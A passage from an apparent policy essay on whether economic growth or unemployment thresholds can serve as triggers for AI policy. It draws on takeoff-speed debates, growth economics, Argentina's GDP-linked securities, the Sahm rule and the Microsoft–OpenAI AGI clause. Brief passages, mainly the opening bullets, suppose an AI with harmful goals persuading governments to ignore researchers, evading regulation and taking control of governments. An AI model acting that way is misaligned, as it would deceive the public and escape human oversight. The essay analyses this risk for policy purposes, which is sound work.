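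- Speeding up the world economy means designing products, testing them and building factories. A conquest can be quicker, and Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
- An AI system with harmful goals might only need to persuade governments to go on ignoring the few researchers who worry about it.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI secret, so that it never reaches the market.
- AI tools for persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problems AI creates.
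- Research might speed up so much that a dangerous system exists before companies have finished rolling out the products of earlier ones.

He later added Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the world's oceans. He thinks it was fairly clear by then whose culture would dominate the world, and that it would have been hard for anyone else to change that. Yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

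He objects to Christiano's doubling test for similar reasons, and gives two stories in which it misleads. In the first, AI products spread slowly, and everyone has years of warning from profitable but limited systems. A more powerful system then passes the point of no return, and growth jumps from 3% to 300%. The test classes this as a fast takeoff, even though people had plenty of time to prepare. In the second, a government requisitions the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy for years, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and the test classes the takeoff as slow.

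Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are close to the lead, and how strange the world has already become. He accepts that this gives no precise criteria, but he would rather sharpen a definition that captures what matters than use a precise one that doesn't. That is reasonable for a researcher thinking about risk, but a court or a bookmaker could not use a definition without precise criteria.

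### Replies and a concession

In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expects output to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies will develop AI products much faster than past products. They could then use each generation to raise output in the months or years before a much better one exists. This reply addresses the delays in the third step. If it is right, faster growth would give at least some warning. But Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

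Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, thought output could take even longer to rise than Kokotajlo had assumed, because a major new technology can lower output at first, as in the productivity J-curve.

Another commenter disputed the historical precedent, arguing that world totals for 1700 don't show Europe's growth, which was already extraordinary for the time. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by historical standards. Between 1500 and 1700 it grew by 0.39% a year, compared with 0.18% for the world. Someone watching Britain would have seen an acceleration before 1700, though in practice nobody had the figures.

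Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should accelerate in a few countries first. He also came to think that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had supposed. The commenter described how a sped-up version of it might look today, with American output doubling in 15 years (4.7% growth a year) and then again in seven (10.4%). Kokotajlo added that, if a slump had come first, economists could respectably explain the faster growth as noise or recovery until about the fifth year of the second doubling, when the point of no return might already have passed.

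The exchange does not settle whether faster growth would come before or after AI transforms the world, so a growth threshold is unreliable as a warning. Waiting for faster growth would be safe only if there were good reason to expect it first. Christiano's argument about product cycles is a plausible forecast, but nobody has been able to check it yet.

### Weak links

Economists have a separate explanation for why AI could be very capable long before output responds. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a large set of tasks that all have to be done. The tasks that people still do slowly, which the paper calls weak links, hold back total output however well machines do the rest.

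The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can replace another entirely. Suppose a company does two equally important tasks, designing and testing, and σ is 0.5. Its output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/T)

where D is the amount of design and T the amount of testing. If both are 1, output is 1. If AI makes design unlimited, D goes to infinity and its term vanishes, but output only rises to 2, because the company still has to test everything at the old speed.

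More generally, if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to cognitive work, which they estimate at a third.

| Tasks made unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | GDP up 0.7% | up 2% | up 6% |
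| Cognitive work (33% of GDP) | GDP up 14% | up 50% | up 238% |

Their preferred value for σ is 0.3, so unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Even a 50% gain, spread over a decade, would add only about four percentage points a year to growth, too little to reach a 30% growth threshold.

The process doesn't stop there, because automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback in two ways. If past patterns continue, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant 2%. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy could have infinite income; it means that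 the model's growth rate rises without limit.)

These figures are still changing. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19% instead of 13%. Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show the faster path reaching 13% growth by 2040. No version shows growth near 30% by 2040.

Little time may remain once the threshold is met. Jones and Tonetti explain the speed of the faster simulation with a simplified version, in which the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(1.06 × g), where g is the current growth rate. That is about nine years at 10% growth and three years at 30%. The full simulation explodes more slowly, so it would allow more warning. Even so, a law that waited for three years of 30% growth could easily take effect after most of the change was over.

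The weakest part of the evidence is the measurement of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". The answers imply that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while growth stayed roughly steady. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum amount by which machines' annual productivity growth exceeds people's falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, which removes most of the basis for the result.

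A blogger who heard Jones speak objects to the forecast for a different reason. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots should match people at general physical work by about 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would be constraints such as energy supply, and the slow improvement of human workers would no longer matter. The data behind the model also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes once machines can do every task. The two sides disagree about when machines will be able to do the last important tasks, which depends mostly on robots.

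The economics of weak links also gives Kokotajlo's argument some support. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking one link can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The formula has the same asymmetry. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software raises output by 2%, but cutting software to a hundredth of its current level would lower output by about two-thirds if firms had no time to adapt. An AI system could therefore be dangerous for years before it added much to output.

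### Late 2026 as a test

The gap between ability and output is now large. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two standard assumptions in computer science about how quickly any program can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

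Meanwhile the world economy is growing at about 3% a year, as it was before. Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. Most of the money goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP. These gains come from spending on AI rather than from using it. Furman described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

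This is partly because these discoveries have no price. A proof adds to GDP roughly what it cost in salaries and computing. It may also have little practical use at first. One of the October results lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 in the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a network of a million points, that would save less than 1% of the work, even before counting the new method's extra complexity.

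Software shows weak links more directly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures described the same projects and σ were 0.5, they would fit coding originally being about 36% of the work of releasing a program, with no other step getting faster. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. But programmers may also learn to speed up the other steps.

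Kokotajlo had heard people say that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be raising world output noticeably. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics while output stayed flat, which counts strongly against that inference. This does not show that Kokotajlo's own order of events is right. A famous proof is neither a transformation nor a point of no return, and the same output figures also fit a future in which AI never matters much to the economy.

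The Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes three paths for the American economy from 2026 to 2030, with modest, substantial and extreme change. All three start from the same position in mid-2026, and almost all the divergence between them comes after 2027, so it is not yet possible to tell from national output which path the economy is on.

### Would Anthropic's extreme scenario count?

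In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and American GDP is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI. That difference builds up over several years, so it doesn't meet a threshold of 30% growth in a single year. GDP grows by about 16.6% in the year to the start of 2030 (a logarithmic rate of 15.4%).

| Threshold | Required | Extreme scenario by 2030 | Met? |
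|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Growth over 30% a year | About 16.6% | No |
| Ten times growth without AI | 20% a year | About 16.6% | No |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | Output doubles | Up 40% since mid-2026 | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP growth 3 to 5 times average | 7.3 times the rate without AI | Yes |

Davidson's and Christiano's thresholds apply to world output, so slower growth in the rest of the world would make them even harder to meet.

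The other results look like a transformation. Unemployment reaches 11.9% overall and 17.9% among cognitive workers, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes the macroeconomic consequences as well beyond those of any event in history. It would be odd if a test for transformative AI gave a negative result in such a year.

Defenders of a 30% growth threshold can answer that the scenario stops in 2030, while growth is still accelerating. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback from AI to research, so growth might pass 30% a few years later. This is a fair reply if the purpose is to date the transformation in retrospect, but a threshold that might be crossed years later is less useful to the nearly one in five cognitive workers who have no job in 2030 in the scenario.

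### Growth without AI

Output can also jump when nothing transformative has happened. In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office raised its estimate of real GDP growth in 2015 from 7.8% to 26.3%. Multinational companies had moved patents and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries. When an Irish subsidiary owns a patent, goods that a contractor makes for it in another country can count as Irish output. The economist Paul Krugman called the result "leprechaun economics". The statistics office has since published a modified measure of national income that leaves out much of this activity.

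Ireland's growth fell short of 30%, but it would have passed a 20% threshold. AI could make such cases more common, because an AI company's main asset is its trained model, which is as easy to move on paper as a patent. If a company sold its models to a subsidiary in a small low-tax country, that country's GDP could jump, and AI would appear to be the cause.

Guyana's growth was real but came from oil. The country has about 800,000 people and began offshore production in December 2019. Its GDP grew by about 43% in 2020, while most of the world was in recession, and by more than 60% in 2022. Over the five years to 2024, output rose roughly fivefold, an average of about 40% a year. Guyana met Davidson's growth rate in most of those years and easily achieved a four-year doubling.

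Rebounds can be even faster. Libya's output fell by at least half during its 2011 civil war and grew by more than 80% the next year, but remained below its pre-war level.

World totals largely avoid these false alarms. Ireland made up about a third of 1% of world output in 2015, so growth of 26% there could add less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth, and much of that growth was only a transfer from other countries. But world totals are also slow to show an acceleration that begins in one place. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, grew by 30% while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would be only about 10%.

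The suggestion to watch the leading countries therefore needs a careful definition of "leading". Ireland is one of the world's richest countries by GDP per person, so a definition based on that measure alone would include it. A minimum size of, say, 5% of world output would exclude Ireland, Guyana and Libya and keep the United States and China, but it would not exclude a large country's recovery from a war.

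### How much of the growth is due to AI?

A definition could also require that AI caused the growth. This would rule out Guyana, but applying it would require estimating how much the economy would have grown without AI, which nobody can observe.

Answering even Furman's narrow question about the effect of building data centres requires several judgements. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, including $70 billion on imported equipment. Only the other $30 billion adds directly to American GDP. The true effect is smaller if the electricians working on the data centres would otherwise have built flats, and larger if their wages lead to more spending elsewhere.

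Weak links make the problem worse, because the effects of two technologies can't simply be added when each depends on the other. In the formula for the company with two equally important tasks, output doubles from 1 to 2 if AI doubles one task and new power stations double the other. AI alone would have raised output from 1 to 1.33, a third of the gain. But with the power stations already built, adding AI raises output from 1.33 to 2, two-thirds of the gain. Both calculations are correct, so a contract that depended on whether AI had caused "most" of the growth would be hard to settle.

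A very high threshold for world output partly avoids the question of whether AI caused the growth. If Kokotajlo is right that nothing but AI could speed up world growth in the near future, then 30% growth would by itself be good evidence of AI, once observers had ruled out recovery from a disaster. Growth that only met a lower threshold would be harder to attribute. Economists still disagree about whether AI explains American productivity growth of about 2% a year, and they could also disagree about the cause if productivity growth tripled.

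Lowering the growth threshold from 30% to 15% a year would catch Anthropic's extreme scenario, but any rule that covers small countries would then raise a false alarm for Ireland in 2015. Both thresholds would miss a scenario in which AI takes control of governments while growth stays at 3%.

| | Growth passes 30% a year | Growth stays below 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has transformed the world** | Correct signal: machines do every task, including building more machines, and world output explodes | Miss: the point of no return comes before firms adopt AI widely, or growth reaches only 16.6% as in Anthropic's extreme scenario |
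| **AI has not transformed the world** | False alarm: Guyana's oil boom, or Libya's recovery in 2012 | Correct negative: the world economy in 2026, on present evidence |

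## How have economic thresholds worked as triggers in contracts and laws?

Governments and companies have made large payments depend on economic thresholds. Argentina issued securities that paid only when its economy grew fast enough. The United States lengthens unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising. Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract whose terms would change once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). A law that used a growth threshold to detect transformative AI would face many of the same problems as these arrangements, although nobody designed these thresholds for that purpose.

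### Argentina's growth-linked securities

In December 2001, Argentina announced that it would stop paying more than $80 billion of debt, then the largest government default in history. In 2005 it offered its creditors new bonds worth far less than the old ones. The government expected long-run growth of about 3% a year, but some creditors thought 4.5% or 5% more likely and wanted better terms. According to the London High Court judgment in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023), Argentina resolved the disagreement by offering securities that would pay extra if the economy outperformed the government's forecast.

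The contract includes a table of GDP for every year from 2005 to 2034. Holders receive a payment for a given year only if it meets three conditions:

- Real GDP is above the level in the table.
- Real GDP grew faster that year than the table did.
- Total payments stay within 48% of the securities' face value.

If GDP meets both conditions, the holders share 5% of the amount by which it exceeds the table, converted to current prices. Early drafts required only that GDP be above the table, but an economy that had grown quickly in the past could stay above it while barely growing. The two conditions together also rule out payment for a rebound, because an economy recovering from a slump has to get back above the table first.

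For several years the securities worked as intended. Argentina paid about $10 billion in total but nothing for 2009 or 2012, years in which both sides agree the economy grew only 0.85% and 1.9%.

### How a new base year cancelled a payment

For 2013, the table required growth of 3.22% (372,754 / 361,125 − 1, in millions of 1993 pesos). Argentina's statistical office still measured real GDP at 1993 prices, although international guidelines recommend a new base year every five to ten years. The IMF suspected that the old method overstated GDP. It censured Argentina over its statistics in February 2013 and later gave it until March 2014 to produce new GDP figures.

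On 27 March 2014 the office published GDP at 2004 prices. By September it estimated that GDP had grown 2.93% in 2013. The government had set aside money for a payment in its 2014 budget, but it announced that it owed nothing because growth was below the 3.22% threshold.

The lawyers who drafted the contract expected a change of base year, so they included a clause that multiplies each year's figure in the table by a fraction, GDP at the new prices divided by GDP at 1993 prices. Argentina calculated this fraction once, for 2012, and applied it to every later year. Multiplying the whole table by the same number leaves its growth rates unchanged, so the required growth stayed at 3.22%.

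The investors said that each year needed its own fraction. Let B be the figure in the table, N be GDP at the new prices and O be GDP at the old ones. A payment for 2013 then requires

N₂₀₁₃ / N₂₀₁₂ > (B₂₀₁₃ × N₂₀₁₃ / O₂₀₁₃) / (B₂₀₁₂ × N₂₀₁₂ / O₂₀₁₂)

The new-price figures cancel out, which leaves O₂₀₁₃ / O₂₀₁₂ > B₂₀₁₃ / B₂₀₁₂. On this reading, the new statistics don't affect whether a payment is due, because that depends only on growth at 1993 prices.

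Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the debt restructuring as Argentina's finance secretary, publicly agreed with the investors in 2014. He put the adjusted requirement for 2013 at about 1.38%. That implies growth of nearly 5% at 1993 prices, because 1.0322 × 1.0293 / 1.0138 ≈ 1.048.

| Reading of the clause | Growth in 2013 | Required growth | Payment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |
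| Investors', at 2004 prices | 2.93% | About 1.38% | Yes |
| Investors', at 1993 prices | About 4.8% | 3.22% | Yes |

A gap this large was not unusual. Growth in 2008 was 6.76% at 1993 prices and 3.10% at 2004 prices, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Popplewell, 2024).

Even on Argentina's reading, whether it owed more than €1 billion depended on the statistical office's routine choice of when to switch to a new base year. The office had published figures at 1993 prices for the first three quarters of 2013 and had the data for the fourth. Popplewell notes that if it had waited until 2014 to introduce the new base year, Argentina would have owed the payment for 2013.

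### Twelve years of dispute

Four investors sued in London in 2019 over the euro-denominated securities. In April 2023 Mr Justice Picken ruled that the clause plainly required a new adjustment every year. The investors had also accused Argentina of producing the 2014 figures in bad faith, but Picken declined to decide that claim because they had already won. The rulings depended on the wording of one clause and would have been the same if every statistician had acted honestly, although Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds press US courts to recognise UK judgement* describes them as being about allegations of manipulated data.

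Picken ordered Argentina to pay €1,329,760,063 for 2013 and €233,220,560 in interest, a total of about €1.56 billion. In *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, Phillips (2024) let Argentina appeal only if it first put about €310 million into escrow, because he saw a very high risk that it would not pay if it lost. The Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in June 2024, and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal that October (*Permission to Appeal*, 2024).

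Argentina had a reasonable case on the economics. The investors' reading ties payments to an outdated picture of the economy until 2034. An expert for Argentina gave an example in which GDP falls by 10% at 2004 prices but rises by 3.3% at 1993 prices, so the country would have to pay during a deep recession. Popplewell thought this far-fetched, because the gap between the two growth rates would be almost four times the largest on record since 1950. He accepted that the parties could sensibly have chosen Argentina's version, and that it might be preferable in some respects, but the wording they had agreed on meant something different.

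Popplewell also saw a good reason for investors to want the version they got: under a one-off adjustment, the government could influence what it owed by choosing when to change the base year. English law would forbid it to choose irrationally or for an improper purpose, but it could still pick the cheaper of two legitimate dates.

The judgment requires Argentina to keep producing GDP figures at 1993 prices. According to the experts at the trial, no statistical office had ever done this after adopting a new base year. The investors' *Application Notice* cites a June 2023 court order compelling Argentina to publish GDP data for this purpose. In 2004, before the securities existed, the White House Council of Economic Advisers proposed that governments with such contracts keep calculating GDP by the old method until the contracts ended.

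The investors won in court but have not yet been paid. Buenos Aires Herald's *Hedge funds urge Argentina to pay US$1.5 billion after IMF deal secured* reports that they appealed to the government to open talks, and they have asked American courts to recognise the English judgment. Maza (2026), in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, reports that the dispute was still open in June 2026, when Argentina also faced new claims.

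Holders of similar securities under New York law have had less success. A judge there dismissed nine hedge funds' claims in September 2025 but let the trustee pursue a narrower case, according to *S&C Obtains Dismissal of Claims for Argentina in Litigation Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2025), a notice from Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026) reports that funds including Aurelius then filed a new complaint. Their earlier suit had failed because they had not met the contract's conditions for suing, such as a written request to the trustee from holders of at least 25% of the securities.

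### Ukraine's warrants

Ukraine issued similar securities, called GDP warrants, when it restructured its debt in 2015. They paid nothing if growth was below 3%, 15% of the value of growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of growth above 4%. After Russia's full-scale invasion, GDP fell by almost 29% in 2022 and then grew by more than 5% in 2023. That growth triggered a payment of more than $600 million, although the economy was still about a quarter smaller than before the invasion. The warrants also required a minimum GDP, but it was only about $125 billion at current prices, which Ukraine exceeded even in wartime. Minimum levels of real GDP that rose each year, like Argentina's, would probably have prevented the payment. Ukraine did not pay when the money was due in June 2025, and in December the holders agreed to exchange the warrants for bonds that don't depend on growth.

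### Extended unemployment benefits

In most American states, people who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Under a 1970 federal law, the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment passes certain thresholds, without a legislative vote on each extension.

The programme uses two measures. The insured unemployment rate (IUR) is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. The total unemployment rate (TUR) is the familiar survey-based rate, averaged over three months.

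| Trigger | Current level | Comparison with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for all states | IUR of at least 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the previous two years |
| Optional | IUR of at least 6% | None |
| Optional | TUR of at least 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years |
| Optional, for 20 weeks instead of 13 | TUR of at least 8% | Same as above |

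The comparison with earlier years directs money to states where unemployment has risen, and away from states where it is always high. But it also ends the benefits in a long slump, such as when a state's unemployment rate jumps from 5% to 10% and stays there.

| Year | Unemployment | Lowest rate in previous two years | Rate needed (110% of that) | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5.5% | Off |
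| 2 | 10% | 5% | 5.5% | On |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 5.5% | On |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 11% | Off |

In year 4 unemployment is still twice its old level, and many people have been out of work for years. They lose the extra weeks because unemployment has stopped getting worse.

Something similar happened after the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2010, Congress temporarily let states compare unemployment with any of the previous three years instead of two, which would keep the state in the example eligible for one more year. Even so, almost no state qualified by autumn 2012, although national unemployment was still close to 8%.

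A growth threshold set as a multiple of recent growth would have the same flaw. If AI raised growth from 3% to 30% a year and kept it there, a rule that compared each year with the previous two would switch on in the first year and off in the third.

The compulsory trigger can also miss high unemployment because the IUR counts only workers who claim regular benefits. If 10% of a state's workers are unemployed but only three in ten of them claim those benefits, the IUR is roughly 3%, below the 5% threshold. The trigger based on the TUR avoids this problem, but states normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, and only about a dozen had adopted it before the 2008 crisis. Many more did so after Congress offered in 2009 to pay the full cost temporarily.

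Since 1970 Congress has supplemented the formula with seven temporary programmes of extra benefits, in 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020. It passed the 2008 programme in June of that year, when national unemployment was 5.6% and few states were near their triggers, and then amended or extended it 11 times. When the programme expired at the end of 2013, Extended Benefits did not replace it. National unemployment was 6.7%, above the 6.5% threshold but lower than in the two previous years.

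The automatic programme did better in 2020. Unemployment rose to almost 15% in April, and most states qualified for Extended Benefits by early summer. The formula suits a sudden shock that follows low unemployment. Congress still acted faster, passing its own temporary programme in March.

### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster trigger in 2019. She wanted the government to send money to households automatically at the start of a recession, instead of waiting for Congress to agree on a package. The Sahm rule signals a recession when

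ū(now) − lowest ū in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

where ū is the three-month average of the national unemployment rate. Extended Benefits waits for unemployment to reach a high level, but the Sahm rule needs only a small rise from a recent low, so it can give a signal while unemployment is still 4% or 5%. In past data it identified every American recession since 1970 within a few months.

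In July 2024 the Sahm rule gave a false alarm. Unemployment averaged 4.13% over the three months to July, up 0.53 points from the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.60% and just over the rule's 0.5-point threshold. But no recession followed, and the economy grew by almost 3% that year. Unemployment had risen partly because more people, including recent immigrants, were looking for work. Sahm herself doubted that the United States was in a recession.

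Her proposal set the first round of payments at 0.7% of GDP, so the false alarm would have cost about $200 billion if the proposal had been law. A government might reasonably accept one such mistake in half a century in return for quick help in every real recession. The same error would be harder to accept if the trigger led to something irreversible, such as breaking up a company.

The false alarm also shows that a trigger that worked on past data can fail when conditions change. The rule relied on a historical pattern in which a small rise in unemployment usually led to a larger one, but the pattern failed in 2024 after an unusual change in the supply of workers. AI might change the labour market far more.

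### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI used a threshold based on AI itself. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's Charter already defined AGI, but the announcement included no method for determining when OpenAI had achieved it. OpenAI later said that its board would decide.

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) traces how the clause's terms changed. OpenAI and Microsoft published some of the terms, and the others are known only from journalists' reports.

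| Date | Published by the companies | Reported by journalists |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's licence covers technology from before AGI | – |
| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | – | AGI means systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI | – |
| February 2026 | The definition of AGI and the process for determining it have not changed | – |
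| April 2026 | Payments continue to 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress | OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon prompted the new talks |

The Information, a technology news site, reported the profit test, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The $100 billion was roughly the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. The test therefore measured when those investors had received what they were promised, which had little to do with the AI's capabilities. A popular but narrow product could meet it, while a system that outperformed people at most work might earn very little if competitors offered something just as good and drove down the price.

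The reported wording was also ambiguous, despite its precise profit figure. It required systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have argued that it had reached AGI before earning most of the money. Microsoft could have replied that nobody knows what a system can earn until it has earned it. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI has the same ambiguity between what a system could do and what it has done.

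In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement (OpenAI, 2025) did not name the panel's members or set out its criteria. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that confirmation or until 2030, whichever came first.

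The same agreement made the panel's verdict matter less, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 even if OpenAI achieved AGI before then. It also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. That limit would have been simpler to enforce, since computing power is far easier to measure than AGI.

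The AGI clause lasted six more months in this form. Under the terms of April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, regardless of whether AGI is reached. Willison infers from the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" that the clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The companies reportedly renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract.

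No panel ever had to rule on whether AGI had arrived, so the clause provides no evidence about whether experts could have agreed. But two companies with excellent lawyers and direct access to the technology chose calendar dates over every version of the AGI threshold they had tried.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly to mean that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target. For example, Soviet factories reported new products at inflated prices.

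How much this matters depends on who can influence the number and what they gain from it. Argentina's statistical office came under the Ministry of Economy, which also calculated what the government owed to investors. The contract made the ministry's calculations binding except in cases of bad faith or obvious error. The IMF had its own reasons for demanding new figures, so the change of base year would probably have happened anyway. But investors could not know whether the cost of paying them had influenced its timing, and they would have had the same doubt about any later revision.

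OpenAI's position before October 2025 was similar. Its own board decided whether AGI had been achieved, and the company would have gained from an early declaration by being freed from obligations to Microsoft. A test based on actual profits would also have given OpenAI some control, because a company can delay profits by spending more on research or bring them forward by spending less.

Extended Benefits is harder to manipulate. A federal agency estimates the TUR from a survey of households, and no single unemployed person can noticeably affect the result. But states have some influence over the IUR. If a state makes regular benefits harder to claim, fewer people claim them, the IUR falls, and the state becomes less likely to have to pay its half of Extended Benefits. Even if the state tightens the rules only to save money on regular benefits, the trigger becomes less sensitive.

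An AI company facing new duties at a certain level of growth could have little influence on world GDP, but it could have more on a narrower index, such as one based on the use of its own products. If a trigger relies on data from the companies it regulates, an independent party therefore needs to audit those data.

### What worked

A more precise clause could have prevented Argentina's dispute. In 2004 Eduardo Borensztein, who later testified for Argentina, and his fellow economist Paolo Mauro suggested basing each payment on GDP as estimated on a stated date and ignoring later revisions. A contract that also specified the base year would have left little to dispute. However, a fixed method becomes a less accurate measure as the economy changes, which matters more for a 30-year security than for a law that expires after five years.

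Unemployment figures avoid most of these problems. The national rate comes out every month, usually within days of the month's end, and later revisions are small, so both sides in a dispute would have almost the same number. Argentina's contract was much slower, even when it worked. The ministry had to calculate each payment by 1 November of the following year and make it by 15 December. If world output were growing by 30% a year, it would grow by almost 30% between the end of the measured year and the payment.

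Extended Benefits also has a safeguard against noisy data. Once the extra benefits start in a state, they last at least 13 weeks, and once they stop, they can't restart for at least 13 weeks. This prevents them from switching on and off every few weeks when unemployment hovers around the threshold.

None of these devices stops people from changing the rule. Congress can pass a new programme, and two companies can rewrite a contract if both agree. Such changes can be useful. The temporary programmes of 2008 and 2020 reached people whom the formula would have missed or reached later, and Microsoft and OpenAI got terms that both preferred. Changing the rule is more dangerous when one side has much more power than the other. Phillips' escrow order partly addressed this danger by securing about a fifth of the money before Argentina knew whether it had lost its appeal. A law could likewise require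 AI companies to pay into a fund before growth reached the threshold, while they still thought it might never do so.

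## Which AI policies could an economic index trigger?

An economic index could trigger taxes on AI profits and the sharing of gains, because a government can wait for output data and still collect the money a year later. It is a poor trigger for safety measures or limits on development, because a dangerous AI system may put the outcome beyond people's control before growth speeds up. An index could also trigger income support, but it should use monthly data on jobs instead of annual data on output, because a family that has lost its wages needs help within weeks.

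### Income support

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed matching American policy to the unemployment rate, in three tiers.

| Unemployment | Main policies |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules or incentives to slow the replacement of workers |
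| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with basic income, taxes on AI use and public stakes in AI companies as options to study |

Anthropic chose unemployment because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour's share of national income and the share of people who work or look for work. But it sets no thresholds for these. If unemployment stayed at 5% while wages fell by a third, the framework would not specify which tier applied.

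The top tier is also vague. The highest monthly unemployment rate in the official series, which begins in 1948, was almost 15% in April 2020, but economists put unemployment in 1933 at about 25%. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% by 2030. That is below both figures, so even that scenario would leave the United States in the middle tier.

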